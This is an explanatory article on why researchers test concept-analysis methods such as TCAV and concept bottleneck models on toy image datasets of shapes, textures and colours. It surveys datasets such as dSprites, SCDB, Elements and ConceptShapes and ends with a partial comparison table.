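# Toy image datasets for testing concept analysis: why simple shapes, textures and colours are used, and what they can and cannot show

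## What is concept analysis, and what images does it need?

Concept analysis is a group of methods that link properties a person can name, such as red, striped or triangular, to the internal activity of a neural network. It is part of explainable AI, which aims to make machine-learned systems understandable to people, and most of it so far deals with networks that classify images. For example, a researcher might want to know whether anything inside a network that recognises zebras corresponds to stripes, and whether the answer "zebra" depends on them.

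The results of concept analysis are hard to check. If a researcher concludes that a network trained on photographs uses stripes to classify them, there is no independent record of what the network learned against which to check that conclusion. Researchers therefore often try such methods first on toy datasets, which are small or computer-drawn image sets with a few concepts of shape, texture and colour. Whoever makes the images can decide which concepts determine the class.

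Concept analysis starts from a named property, such as stripes, whereas a heatmap, an older kind of explanation, marks the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out that even an accurate heatmap shows only where in the image the answer came from, not what the network picked up there. If a heatmap highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the colour white or the curve of the belly.

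### From image to class scores

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 12,288 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The results are the layer's activations. For one image, a layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer produces a stack of small maps, which concept analysis usually flattens into one long vector.

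The last layer gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of the training set. This process does not tie individual activations to particular words. The concept "striped" may be spread over hundreds of activations, or the network may not represent it at all.

The formulas below split the network in two at one layer. Here g(x) denotes the activations that image x produces at that layer, and hₖ denotes the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class k.

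### Finding the vector for a concept

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that can label an image or image patch. Scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours all qualify.

Much of the later work builds on a procedure from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The researcher first collects a probe set of images, some that show the concept and some, often chosen at random, that do not. The probe set can be small and need not come from the network's training set. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The researcher then runs the trained network on the probe set, records the activations at one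 layer, and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier labels the concept as present if v · a + b > 0, where a is the activation vector and v and b are found by fitting. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the side where the concept is present.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and two striped images produce (3, 1) and (3, 2) while two plain ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 2). The vertical line where the first activation equals 2 separates the two groups with the widest margin. The direction perpendicular to that line, towards the striped images, is (1, 0), so only the first activation distinguishes striped from plain in this example. Subtracting the average of the plain images' activations from the average of the striped images' activations takes less computation and gives (2, 0), which is the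 same direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this difference of means when the aim is a stable vector.

The images without the concept affect the result as much as the images with it. A classifier trained to separate stripes from random photographs may learn a feature that all texture images share. In many of their experiments, Kim and colleagues therefore compared striped images with dotted and meshed ones, so that the images differed only in the type of texture. Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem in a network that detects melanoma. When they used random skin images as negative examples, their classifiers for medical features were right 50 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when they used images that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

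Those percentages are probe accuracies, or how often the classifier correctly identifies the concept from the activations of images it was not fitted on. Accuracy has to be measured on unseen images because a layer usually has far more activations than the probe set has images, which lets a flat boundary separate almost any two small groups. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for all 148 of their concepts without error on the images used for fitting, but accuracy on unseen images averaged 81%.

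It is easy to read too much into the figure, even when it comes from unseen images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier for a concept such as horse, gathered the horse-free photographs that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second classifier using only those photographs as positive examples. When tested on the real concepts, these second classifiers were still right 74% of the time on average. Much of what an ordinary CAV captures in photographs may therefore be whatever tends to appear with the concept.

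Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether a network uses a concept to make its prediction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) separates this question from whether the network encodes the concept, which probe accuracy does help to answer. For example, a probe can read colour perfectly from one layer even if every later layer ignores it.

### From vector to TCAV score

To test for use, Kim and colleagues nudge the activations a little way along the CAV and see what happens to the class score. For image x and class k, the rate of change is the directional derivative

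S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

Here ∇hₖ(g(x)), the gradient, lists how steeply the class score rises or falls with each activation, and the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive S(x) means that a small step towards the concept raises the score of class k for that image. The TCAV score, from "testing with concept activation vectors", is the share of the class's images for which this holds:

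TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

Suppose the CAV is (1, 0), as in the example above, and three images of a class have gradients (0.5, −1), (−0.2, 2) and (0.1, 0). The derivatives along the CAV are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

Because the score counts only signs, it would still be 2/3 if the first derivative were 500. It can also be misleading about the direction of a concept's influence. For the same images, a concept with the CAV (0, 1) has derivatives of −1, 2 and 0. Its score is 1/3, which suggests a mostly negative influence, although the average derivative is positive. The zero lowers the score just as a negative derivative would, as Schnoor and colleagues also note.

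A score means little without something to compare it with, since the fitting procedure returns a vector for any two sets of images, including two random sets. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs for a concept, each against a different random set, and for comparison fit further vectors that separate one random set from another. They compute TCAV scores for both groups and treat the concept as meaningful for the class if Welch's t-test, a standard test for whether two averages differ, gives a p-value below 0.01. Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

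Random vectors score 0.5 on average, provided hardly any derivative is exactly zero. Swapping the two random piles reverses the vector, so every positive derivative becomes negative and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Both orders are equally likely, so these scores average out to 0.5. A concept whose score stays near 0.5 therefore behaves like a random direction, which is usually taken to mean that it has no consistent effect on the class. But a concept can also score 0.5 if it strongly raises the class score for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half.

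Scores can also change sharply between runs. If the CAV in the example tilts by about eight degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.14), the derivative of the second image moves from −0.2 to just above zero, and the TCAV score rises from 2/3 to 1. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that using ten times as many random images cuts the variance of the CAV about tenfold, yet the variance of the score often stops shrinking, because derivatives near zero keep changing sign. They advise averaging over several runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead propose using all the images to compute one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. Under their statistical assumptions, this score varies no more than the average of several runs. A TCAV score from a single run is therefore not very reliable, especially near the middle of the scale.

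### Discovering concepts, and building them in

All of this assumes that someone has thought of the concept and collected pictures of it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this is a limitation when the relevant cues are local, specific to one dataset or unknown beforehand. Concept discovery works without labelled examples. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) describe an early method, ACE, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They cut the images of a class into segments at three levels of fineness, ran every segment through the network and grouped the resulting activations into 25 clusters. They then discarded clusters that came from only one or a few images. The centre of each remaining cluster serves as a concept vector, and a person has to look at the cluster's segments and decide what, if anything, to call the concept.

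*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score, which measures whether the discovered concepts are sufficient. The score is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that can be recovered from the concepts alone. A set that is missing only one concept can score zero. For example, if the class depends on whether an odd number of features is present, and each feature is present or absent at random, then knowing all the features but one is no better than guessing.

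A sparse autoencoder is a newer tool for discovering concepts. It is a second network that converts the first network's activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one image. It must then rebuild the original activations from that list as closely as it can. Each feature has its own direction in the original space, and that direction is the candidate concept. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model that accepts images then names each feature from the pictures that activate it most. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats ACE and sparse autoencoders as ways of doing the same task, which is to describe activations with a limited set of directions, and finds sparse autoencoders the easiest to scale up.

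Concept bottleneck models avoid the search by building the concepts in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict a list of named concepts first, then the class from those predictions alone. For bird photographs, the list held 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the classes were 200 species. A user can overwrite a predicted attribute, which can change the predicted species. The best bottleneck version misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. But it got only about 3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 9% for linear classifiers fitted to the ordinary network's activations. Training requires concept labels for every image. Later versions use a language model to write the concept list; *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one that pairs GPT-3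 with an automatic tool for matching images to text.

### Training images, probe images and their labels

An image set can serve as a training set, which determines what the network learns, or as a probe set, which determines what the researcher looks for in a network whose weights are fixed. TCAV needs concept labels only for the probe set, so the network may have been trained on images with only class labels. A concept bottleneck model in its original form needs concept labels in the training set. Discovery methods need probe images but no concept labels. The distinction matters when a result looks odd, because a vector that responds to both red and triangles may reflect a training set in which only triangles were red, or a probe set whose red examples all happened to be triangles.

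Concept labels come in two kinds. A whole-image label records only that a concept, such as stripes, occurs somewhere in the image, which is all that a CAV requires. A region label also records where, usually as a mask that marks every pixel belonging to the concept, but sometimes as a box or a centre point. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, needs masks because it enlarges the activation map of a single unit to the size of the image and measures how well the active area overlaps with each concept's mask. Whole-image labels can be derived from masks, but masks can't be derived from whole-image labels. The missing information matters when an image contains several objects, because the whole-image labels "striped" and "triangle" fit both a striped triangle and a plain triangle beside a striped square. Drawing masks by hand on photographs is slow, but a program that draws an image places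 every object itself and can save the masks as it goes.

A toy dataset is a small or computer-drawn image set with few, simple concepts, made or chosen for controlled tests. It can serve as a training set, a probe set or both. Schwalbe lists such sets separately from large photograph collections and recommends them for first experiments and comparisons. The list includes a few sets of real photographs, such as close-ups of traffic signs. "Toy" describes the content rather than the number of images. dSprites has 737,280 images, in which only the shape, size, orientation and position of a single figure vary, while Broden, a collection of annotated photographs, has 63,305 images and 1,197 concept classes.

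## Why test first on simple shapes, textures and colours?

There is no record of the concepts that a network trained on photographs uses, so researchers can't check whether an explanation of the network is correct. They can judge only whether it sounds plausible. That doesn't help much, because people most want explanations when a network has learned something they didn't expect.

One compromise is to paste known objects into real scenes, as the BIM benchmark of 2019 does. Nicolson and colleagues object that real images still make it hard to tell how a concept relates to the predicted class, or how similar the concepts are to one another. Their dataset, Elements, instead consists entirely of drawn images of small coloured and textured shapes, with classes such as "contains a striped triangle". If a network labels new images for this class almost perfectly, and has learned the class rule rather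 than a shortcut, then an explanation that gives stripes no role is wrong.

### Concepts that photographs tie together

The sky is often blue, so a vector fitted to photographs of sky will probably respond to blue as well. It is hard to measure how much from photographs, because grey and red skies are rarer and differ from blue skies in more than colour.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, give an idea of how much such cues overlap. From ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they picked 12 classes that they expected shape to distinguish, and trained separate networks on reduced versions of the images. A network given only the object's outline and depth was right 90% of the time. One given only four grey patches cut from inside the object was still right 84% of the time, and one given only scrambled colours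 was right 71% of the time, where guessing would give about 8%. A network trained on the full photographs could therefore do well by relying on any of these cues, and you couldn't tell which from its accuracy.

When a program draws the images, researchers can control which concepts appear together. Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of Elements that differ only in how red relates to triangles. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be other colours. In the third, only triangles can be red, and every triangle is red. If networks trained on these versions represent red differently, the difference must come from that change or from chance variation between training runs.

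### One network, two sets of photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on the probe photographs. They took a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, first with ADE20k (19,733 images) as the probe set and then with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden, the collection of annotated photographs mentioned above.

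The explanations differed a lot between ADE20k and Pascal. One method predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in an image. For the class "hockey arena", the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection, which labels single units, gave very different labels to about half of the 123 units it could label with both datasets (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). It labelled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

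CAVs also changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts on each set and compared each concept's two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts well. For "rock", the two classifiers ranked an image with a rock above one without 93% and 83% of the time, yet the cosine between their vectors was −0.02.

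The likely cause is that the two sets contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues also retrained only the network's last layer on each probe set to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Because it could use all the activations rather than a list of named concepts, they treat these figures as an upper limit on what a concept explanation from those images could account for.

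Some researchers advise choosing probe images that resemble the training set. This is difficult with photographs because few large sets have concept labels, but a program that draws the training images can easily draw similar probe images too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were typically harder to learn than the classes they were used to explain. This matters because explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises those objects first. They fitted linear classifiers for the Broden concepts to the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first, adjusted for how common those images are. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a set of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9%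 for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts used to explain it.

This comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, which were trained directly on bird attributes, predicted those attributes with few errors. Still, if a concept can barely be read from a network's activations, the network probably doesn't use it to reach its answer. Drawn shapes largely avoid this problem. In Elements, probe accuracy for shapes was above 93% in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues examined.

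In the third part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can use. They recruited 125 people online and asked most of them to mark which concepts from a list were present in a series of photographs. People found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds as the list grew. The class implied by their choices matched the network's answer about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. A comparison group that saw example photographs instead of concepts guessed the network's answer correctly 60% of the time, so the concepts helped only a little.

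Most participants (82%) preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based more on participants' preferences than on any sudden drop in performance, and most participants knew little about machine learning, so developers might accept longer lists. A toy dataset with a few shapes, colours and textures has well under 32 concepts.

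### What has followed

Two studies described above support the concern about probe images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used photographs without horses, and Wenkmann and Garreau studied random images.

Other researchers have tried to avoid collecting photographs at all. Motivated by the cost of labels in medicine, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, make concept vectors from written descriptions, using models such as CLIP that link images to text. For *Visual-TCAV* (2024), the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures for each of six concepts, including "arches" and "pipes", from the concept's name alone. They still had to remove errors by hand. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) sets out to test what happens to explanations when such pictures replace real ones, and warns that generated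 pictures may contain artefacts and vary less than photographs.

Generating pictures from prompts makes probe sets easier to build, but the pictures don't come with a reliable record of their contents. Someone has to check that a picture generated from the prompt "arches" shows arches, which is unnecessary when a program has placed every shape. Better probe images also don't reveal which concepts a network trained on photographs actually uses.

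### Labels, drawing time and layers

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden by merging five annotated image sets. Its 1,197 concept classes vary widely in size. Colours have 59,250 images each on average, textures 140 and scenes 38, and a concept needed at least 10 to be included. Colours have so many because a program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel, whereas the other labels come from annotated collections. Ten images are very few for a probe. If a researcher holds back two for testing, each counts for half of the measured success on that concept.

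A 2018 revision, Broden+, merged similar classes and dropped those with the fewest images, which left 1,002 classes with at least 20 images each. It also dropped the colours. Bau and colleagues note that a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if a person would recognise the concept at once. With drawn images, a researcher who needs another thousand striped triangles can produce them with labels.

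Simple images are also faster to draw, which matters for experiments like the one with red triangles, where each question needs a new version of the data. According to Nicolson and colleagues, Elements takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes. At those rates, 100,000 images would take about seven minutes for Elements and more than four and a half days for CLEVR. The difference hardly matters for a fixed dataset, because someone renders it once and everyone else downloads it.

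Finally, small networks can learn simple images, which makes it practical to examine every layer. The same concept can receive conflicting TCAV scores in different layers, so the choice of layer can change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues point out that analysing all layers may take too much computation to be practical, and that it is unclear which ones to pick. With 30 CAVs per concept, ten concepts and 16 layers, a researcher has to fit 4,800 classifiers, each of which may have to handle hundreds of thousands of activations in a large network. This advantage of simple images matters less as computing gets cheaper.

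### Why these three properties

A drawing program can change an object's shape, texture or colour without changing anything else, for example by turning a red striped triangle blue. A concept like "kitchen" can't be changed on its own in this way, because turning a kitchen into another room means changing most of the picture. Simple shapes, textures and colours are also easy to name, and few people would disagree about whether a drawn triangle is red.

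There is also some biological support for treating shape, texture and colour separately. Ge and colleagues cite research on separate pathways for these features in primate brains, and earlier proposals that they are separate components in identifying an object. Which feature matters depends on the task. Texture distinguishes a zebra from a horse, while shape distinguishes a zebra from a car painted with zebra stripes. A toy dataset's class rule can reproduce either situation.

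Broden already had categories for texture and colour, but it covered shape only indirectly, through objects and their parts. Toy datasets include shape less because of Broden than because of a long dispute over whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture or by shape.

### The dispute over texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture in the style of another, for example to give a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images and recorded whether people and networks answered with the shape or the texture. Excluding answers that matched neither, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. When they trained the same design on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random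 paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference therefore depended heavily on the training images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. They argue that the texture in the repainted images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment clicked on silhouette icons to answer, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture, and 92% when the images were grey. It kept only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% in that test, and a ResNet-50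 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

They conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape. They also find that this varies by subject, with networks relying more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. They acknowledge that shuffling adds false edges between the pieces and that smoothing leaves some texture behind.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both tests. One of their objections is that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. They built a new set of images that show shape alone or texture alone, using classes such as hourglass and brain coral that are recognisable from one cue. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost even,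 against 0.77 on the repainted images. Networks that were more sensitive to both cues also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. The near-even result depends partly on which classes they chose, and they concede that traces of shape are hard to remove from a texture image.

The 2018 claim therefore no longer holds for convolutional networks in general, but no agreed measurement has replaced it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the test images separate shape from texture. Photographs never do so completely, but in a drawn image the outline and the fill pattern can be set separately.

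In her review, Schwalbe recommends simple datasets only for first experiments and comparisons. For practical evaluation of large networks, she turns to large and varied collections of photographs. She also notes that most concept analysis up to 2022 had studied networks much smaller than those needed for tasks such as automated driving.

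## Which toy datasets exist, and how do they compare?

Schwalbe's review tabulates the image sets that researchers had used by 2022 for supervised concept analysis, which needs labelled examples of each concept. She sorts them into three groups: large collections of varied photographs, such as ImageNet and Broden; photographs from one domain, such as faces or birds; and simple or toy datasets.

The simple group has seven sets, four photographic and three drawn. It leaves out drawn sets that researchers made for other purposes, and several more have appeared since. Some figures in the table need correcting or explaining.

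### Photographs with simple labels

GTSRB, the German Traffic Signs Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 close-up photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and each comes with a box around the sign. Because signs have standard designs, concept labels take little work to add. In 2020 Schwalbe and Schels cropped the photographs so that every sign was centred and the same size. Each letter on a given kind of sign then appeared in the same place in every photograph, so they could label letters automatically.

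Because sign designs are standardised, some concepts also occur only together. The only octagonal sign on German roads is the red stop sign, so GTSRB has no octagons in other colours. An augmented version, A-GTSRB, is about 60% larger and includes new combinations of shape and colour, and signs with patches added to the background. Schwalbe's text lists labels for five main colours, five border colours, four shapes, ten letters and 13 symbols, which makes 37, but her table gives 32 concepts. The figures would agree if the main and border colours were counted as the same five concepts.

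Three other photographic sets each cover one type of concept. The Flickr Material Database has 100 photographs for each of ten materials. Google-512 has 512 pictures for each of 11 basic colour words, collected with Google's search engine. Describable Textures covers 47 textures and supplies the texture part of Broden. According to Schwalbe, Gu and Tresp used all three in 2019 to test a method for locating concepts. The sets are useful for probing networks trained on other photographs, but less useful for studying, for example, how a network separates colour from shape, because none has labels for both.

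### Every combination exactly once

dSprites and 3dshapes come from research on disentanglement, which tries to make networks represent independent factors of an image in separate units. Both sets have images of 64 by 64 pixels, and both contain every combination of their factor values exactly once.

A dSprites image shows one flat shape on a black background. There are three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which gives

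3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

A 3dshapes image shows one solid object in the middle of a room. The floor, the wall and the object can each have ten hues, and there are eight sizes, four shapes and 15 camera angles:

10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images.

Schwalbe's table lists four concepts for dSprites and six for 3dshapes. These figures count factors, with position counted once, whereas her figure for A-GTSRB counts each colour and letter separately. Counting each value separately would give dSprites 113 concepts (3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32) and 3dshapes 57. Neither method works very well, because a value such as the 23rd of 40 orientations has no name. In dSprites, only the three shapes and coarse groups such as "small" or "on the left" are concepts in the usual sense. The table also describes the concepts in 3dshapes as shape and spatial properties, although three of its six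 factors are colours.

Since every combination occurs once, no factor predicts another. To create a correlation, a researcher has to leave images out. Suppose the researcher wants every red object in 3dshapes to have the same shape. A tenth of the images show a red object, and three quarters of those have a different shape, so the researcher deletes 36,000 images and keeps 444,000. If every object of that shape must also be red, 336,000 images remain.

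Neither set comes with classes, so the researcher defines them by choosing a factor, such as shape, for the network to predict.

### Sets with more elaborate class rules

Other sets have classes that depend on several concepts at once. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), which imitates the diagnosis of skin lesions. A large shape on a black background stands for the lesion, and smaller shapes on top of it stand for the signs a doctor would look for. The smaller shapes vary in colour, position and rotation, and they are semi-transparent, so they can overlap without hiding one another.

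There are two classes. An image belongs to class C1 if its large shape contains any of these combinations:

- a hexagon and a star
- an ellipse and a star
- a triangle, an ellipse and a "starmarker", which is a separate symbol from the star

Class C2 requires one of three combinations: a pentagon and a tripod; a star and a tripod; or a rectangle, a star and a starmarker. The generator adds more small shapes at random, provided they don't break these rules. Two of the ten concepts, cross and line, are unrelated to the class. Random shapes also appear outside the large one as a distraction.

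The 6,000 SCDB images listed in Schwalbe's table are only those for training concept classifiers. Lucieri and colleagues provide another 7,500 for the classification task, split into 4,800 for training, 1,200 for validation and 1,500 for testing. Schwalbe also gives the third combination for C1 as a triangle, an ellipse and a star, which would be redundant because an ellipse and a star are already enough for C1.

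SCDB has region labels, but they are rough because each mask is the smallest circle that encloses a small shape. A long, thin shape fills little of its circle, so a method that traced it perfectly would still score poorly on overlap with the mask.

Yeh and colleagues made a dataset with 15 shapes in 2020 to test concept discovery. Nicolson and colleagues point out that each object in it represents a single concept, its shape. The dataset therefore can't be used to study what happens when two properties, such as red and triangular, occur together in the same object.

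A dataset from November 2026 has class rules that also require some concepts to be absent. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to test FLUENT, a method that explains a classification by choosing the most likely rule from a list written by experts. The dataset's concepts are 16 visual patterns with invented names, placed at random positions and sizes on a tiled background. For example, an image belongs to the class Kallow if it contains an Alorn or a Vornex, and a Frib or a Voop, but no Krad, Zandool, Heffix or Sorbax.

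Each of the three classes has two such rules. Twelve patterns appear in at least one rule, and the other four are irrelevant to the class. Mirhaji and colleagues checked every combination of patterns to make sure none satisfies two rules at once.

The set has weaknesses as a controlled test. Mirhaji and colleagues don't specify how they chose the backgrounds, and they acknowledge that a network could use the backgrounds as a shortcut. The mix of images also changes with the size of the training set. Of 100 test images in the class Vumble, 33 followed its first rule with 500 training images per class, and 62 did with 5,000. If a method does better with more training images, the different mix may be part of the reason.

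SHAPES (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, February 2026) has simpler images but many more classes. Each image shows a square, circle, triangle or hexagon in red, green, blue or purple, on a background in one of the three remaining colours. Each combination is a class, giving 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 classes. Small black polygons cover parts of the image to make the task harder.

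Hill and colleagues use SHAPES to test whether a method can find finer concepts than the ones it was given. The network receives labels for only five concepts: polygon, light shape, dark shape, light background and dark background. Since each shape and background is either light or dark, these labels can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups of images. Hill and colleagues hold back 12 finer labels (four shapes, four shape colours and four background colours) to check what the method found.

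In SHAPES, the shape and background never have the same colour. This correlation is easy to miss, and it means that a vector for "red shape" may also respond to the absence of red in the background.

### Sets with adjustable correlations

In Elements, researchers can choose which properties go together. The standard version has 14 concepts: six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spots and diagonal stripes). The simple version has ten, with three colours, four shapes and the same textures. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels and contains four objects, which also vary in brightness, size, position and how the texture lines up with the outline.

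Every combination of two or three concepts of different types is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". The simple version has 33 pairs (3 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 3) and 36 triples (3 × 4 × 3), for a total of 69 classes. The same calculation gives 153 for the standard version. An image can belong to many classes because it has four objects. Nicolson and colleagues also made a version in which some classes depend on position, such as "blue triangles on the top".

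The probe images for Elements differ from its training images. In a positive example for red, all four objects are red, while the negative examples are random images from the dataset. If the generator chose evenly among three colours, about 80% of those random images would contain at least one red object. A vector for red fitted to these images therefore separates images where every object is red from images with the usual mix of colours, rather than separating images that contain red from images that don't.

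Opsahl and Antun (2024) instead tie concepts to classes in ConceptShapes, the dataset they present in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. They made it because they considered the labels of a popular set of bird photographs unreliable. In that set, all birds of a species have the same labels, even for a tail or belly that isn't visible.

A ConceptShapes image contains two shapes, and the pair determines the class. With four shapes to choose from there are 10 possible pairs, with five there are 15, and with six there are 21. The labelled concepts are other properties, each with two values:

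- size (big or small)
- outline thickness (thick or thin)
- fill colour (blue or yellow)
- outline colour (red or white)
- stripes (present or absent)

Four optional concepts describe the colour and stripes of the upper and lower halves of the background. The shape concepts apply to both shapes, so if one is striped, the other is too.

The user sets a number s between 0.5 and 1 to control how closely the concepts follow the class. Each class has a list of typical concepts. The generator includes each typical concept with probability s and every other concept with probability 1 − s. When s is 0.5, each concept is equally likely to be present or absent whatever the class, and when s is 1, all images of a class have exactly the same concepts.

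To see the effect of values in between, suppose that stripes are typical of the class triangle–triangle but not of hexagon–pentagon. If the two classes are equally common, a striped image is s / (1 − s) times as likely to come from triangle–triangle as from hexagon–pentagon. This ratio is 1 when s is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and 49 when it is 0.98, the value that Opsahl and Antun used in their main experiments. Even at 0.98, the chance that an image matches its class's typical pattern on all nine concepts is 0.98⁹, or about 83%.

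Raising s also makes two concepts appear together more often if they are typical of the same classes, as blue fill and thick outlines might be. When s is 1, they always appear together, so the images cannot be used to tell them apart. Elements can also link two concepts more directly, by allowing only certain combinations within an object.

Another difference is that the class rule in Elements includes the labelled concepts, whereas the rule in ConceptShapes depends only on the two shapes, which are not labelled concepts. When s is above 0.5, stripes and colours in ConceptShapes are therefore shortcuts, and a network that classifies the images accurately may have used them, the shapes, or both.

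Three older sets also allow some control over correlations. A Navon figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the large letter acts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each Trifeature image shows an object with a shape, a texture and a colour. Hermann and Lampinen used both sets in 2020 to study how networks represent features. Nicolson and colleagues consider both sets suitable for many of the same questions as Elements, but not for those about location, because each image has only one large object. CLEVR, which was made to test systems that answer questions about images, has several objects per scene but is slow to render.

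### The sets side by side

Like Schwalbe's table, this one gives the number of images for the rarest concept. For dSprites and 3dshapes, this is the number of images with the rarest factor value, which is a single orientation in dSprites (737,280 / 40) and a single camera angle in 3dshapes (480,000 / 15). A dash means the works discussed above don't give a figure.

| Dataset | Photographed or drawn | Concept types | Concepts | Images | Fewest images per concept | Labels | Objects per image | Correlations adjustable? | Class rule stated? |
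|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Photographed | Colour, shape, letters | 10 | Over 50,000 | 211 | Region | One sign | No | No |
| A-GTSRB | Photographed, then altered | Colour, shape, letters, symbols | 32 | Over 70,000 | 211 | Image | One sign | No | No |
| Flickr Material Database | Photographed | Material | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | Image | Not controlled | No | No |
| Google-512 | Photographed | Colour | 11 | 5,632 | 512 | Image | Not controlled | No | No |
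| Describable Textures | Photographed | Texture | 47 | – | – | Image | Not controlled | No | No |
| dSprites | Drawn | Shape, size, orientation, position | 5 factors | 737,280 | 18,432 | Image and position | One | By leaving images out | User chooses a factor |
| 3dshapes | Drawn | Colour, shape, size, camera angle | 6 factors | 480,000 | 32,000 | Image | One | By leaving images out | User chooses a factor |
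| SCDB | Drawn | Shape | 10 | 7,500 for classes, 6,000 for concepts | Evenly spread | Region (circles) | Several | No | Yes |
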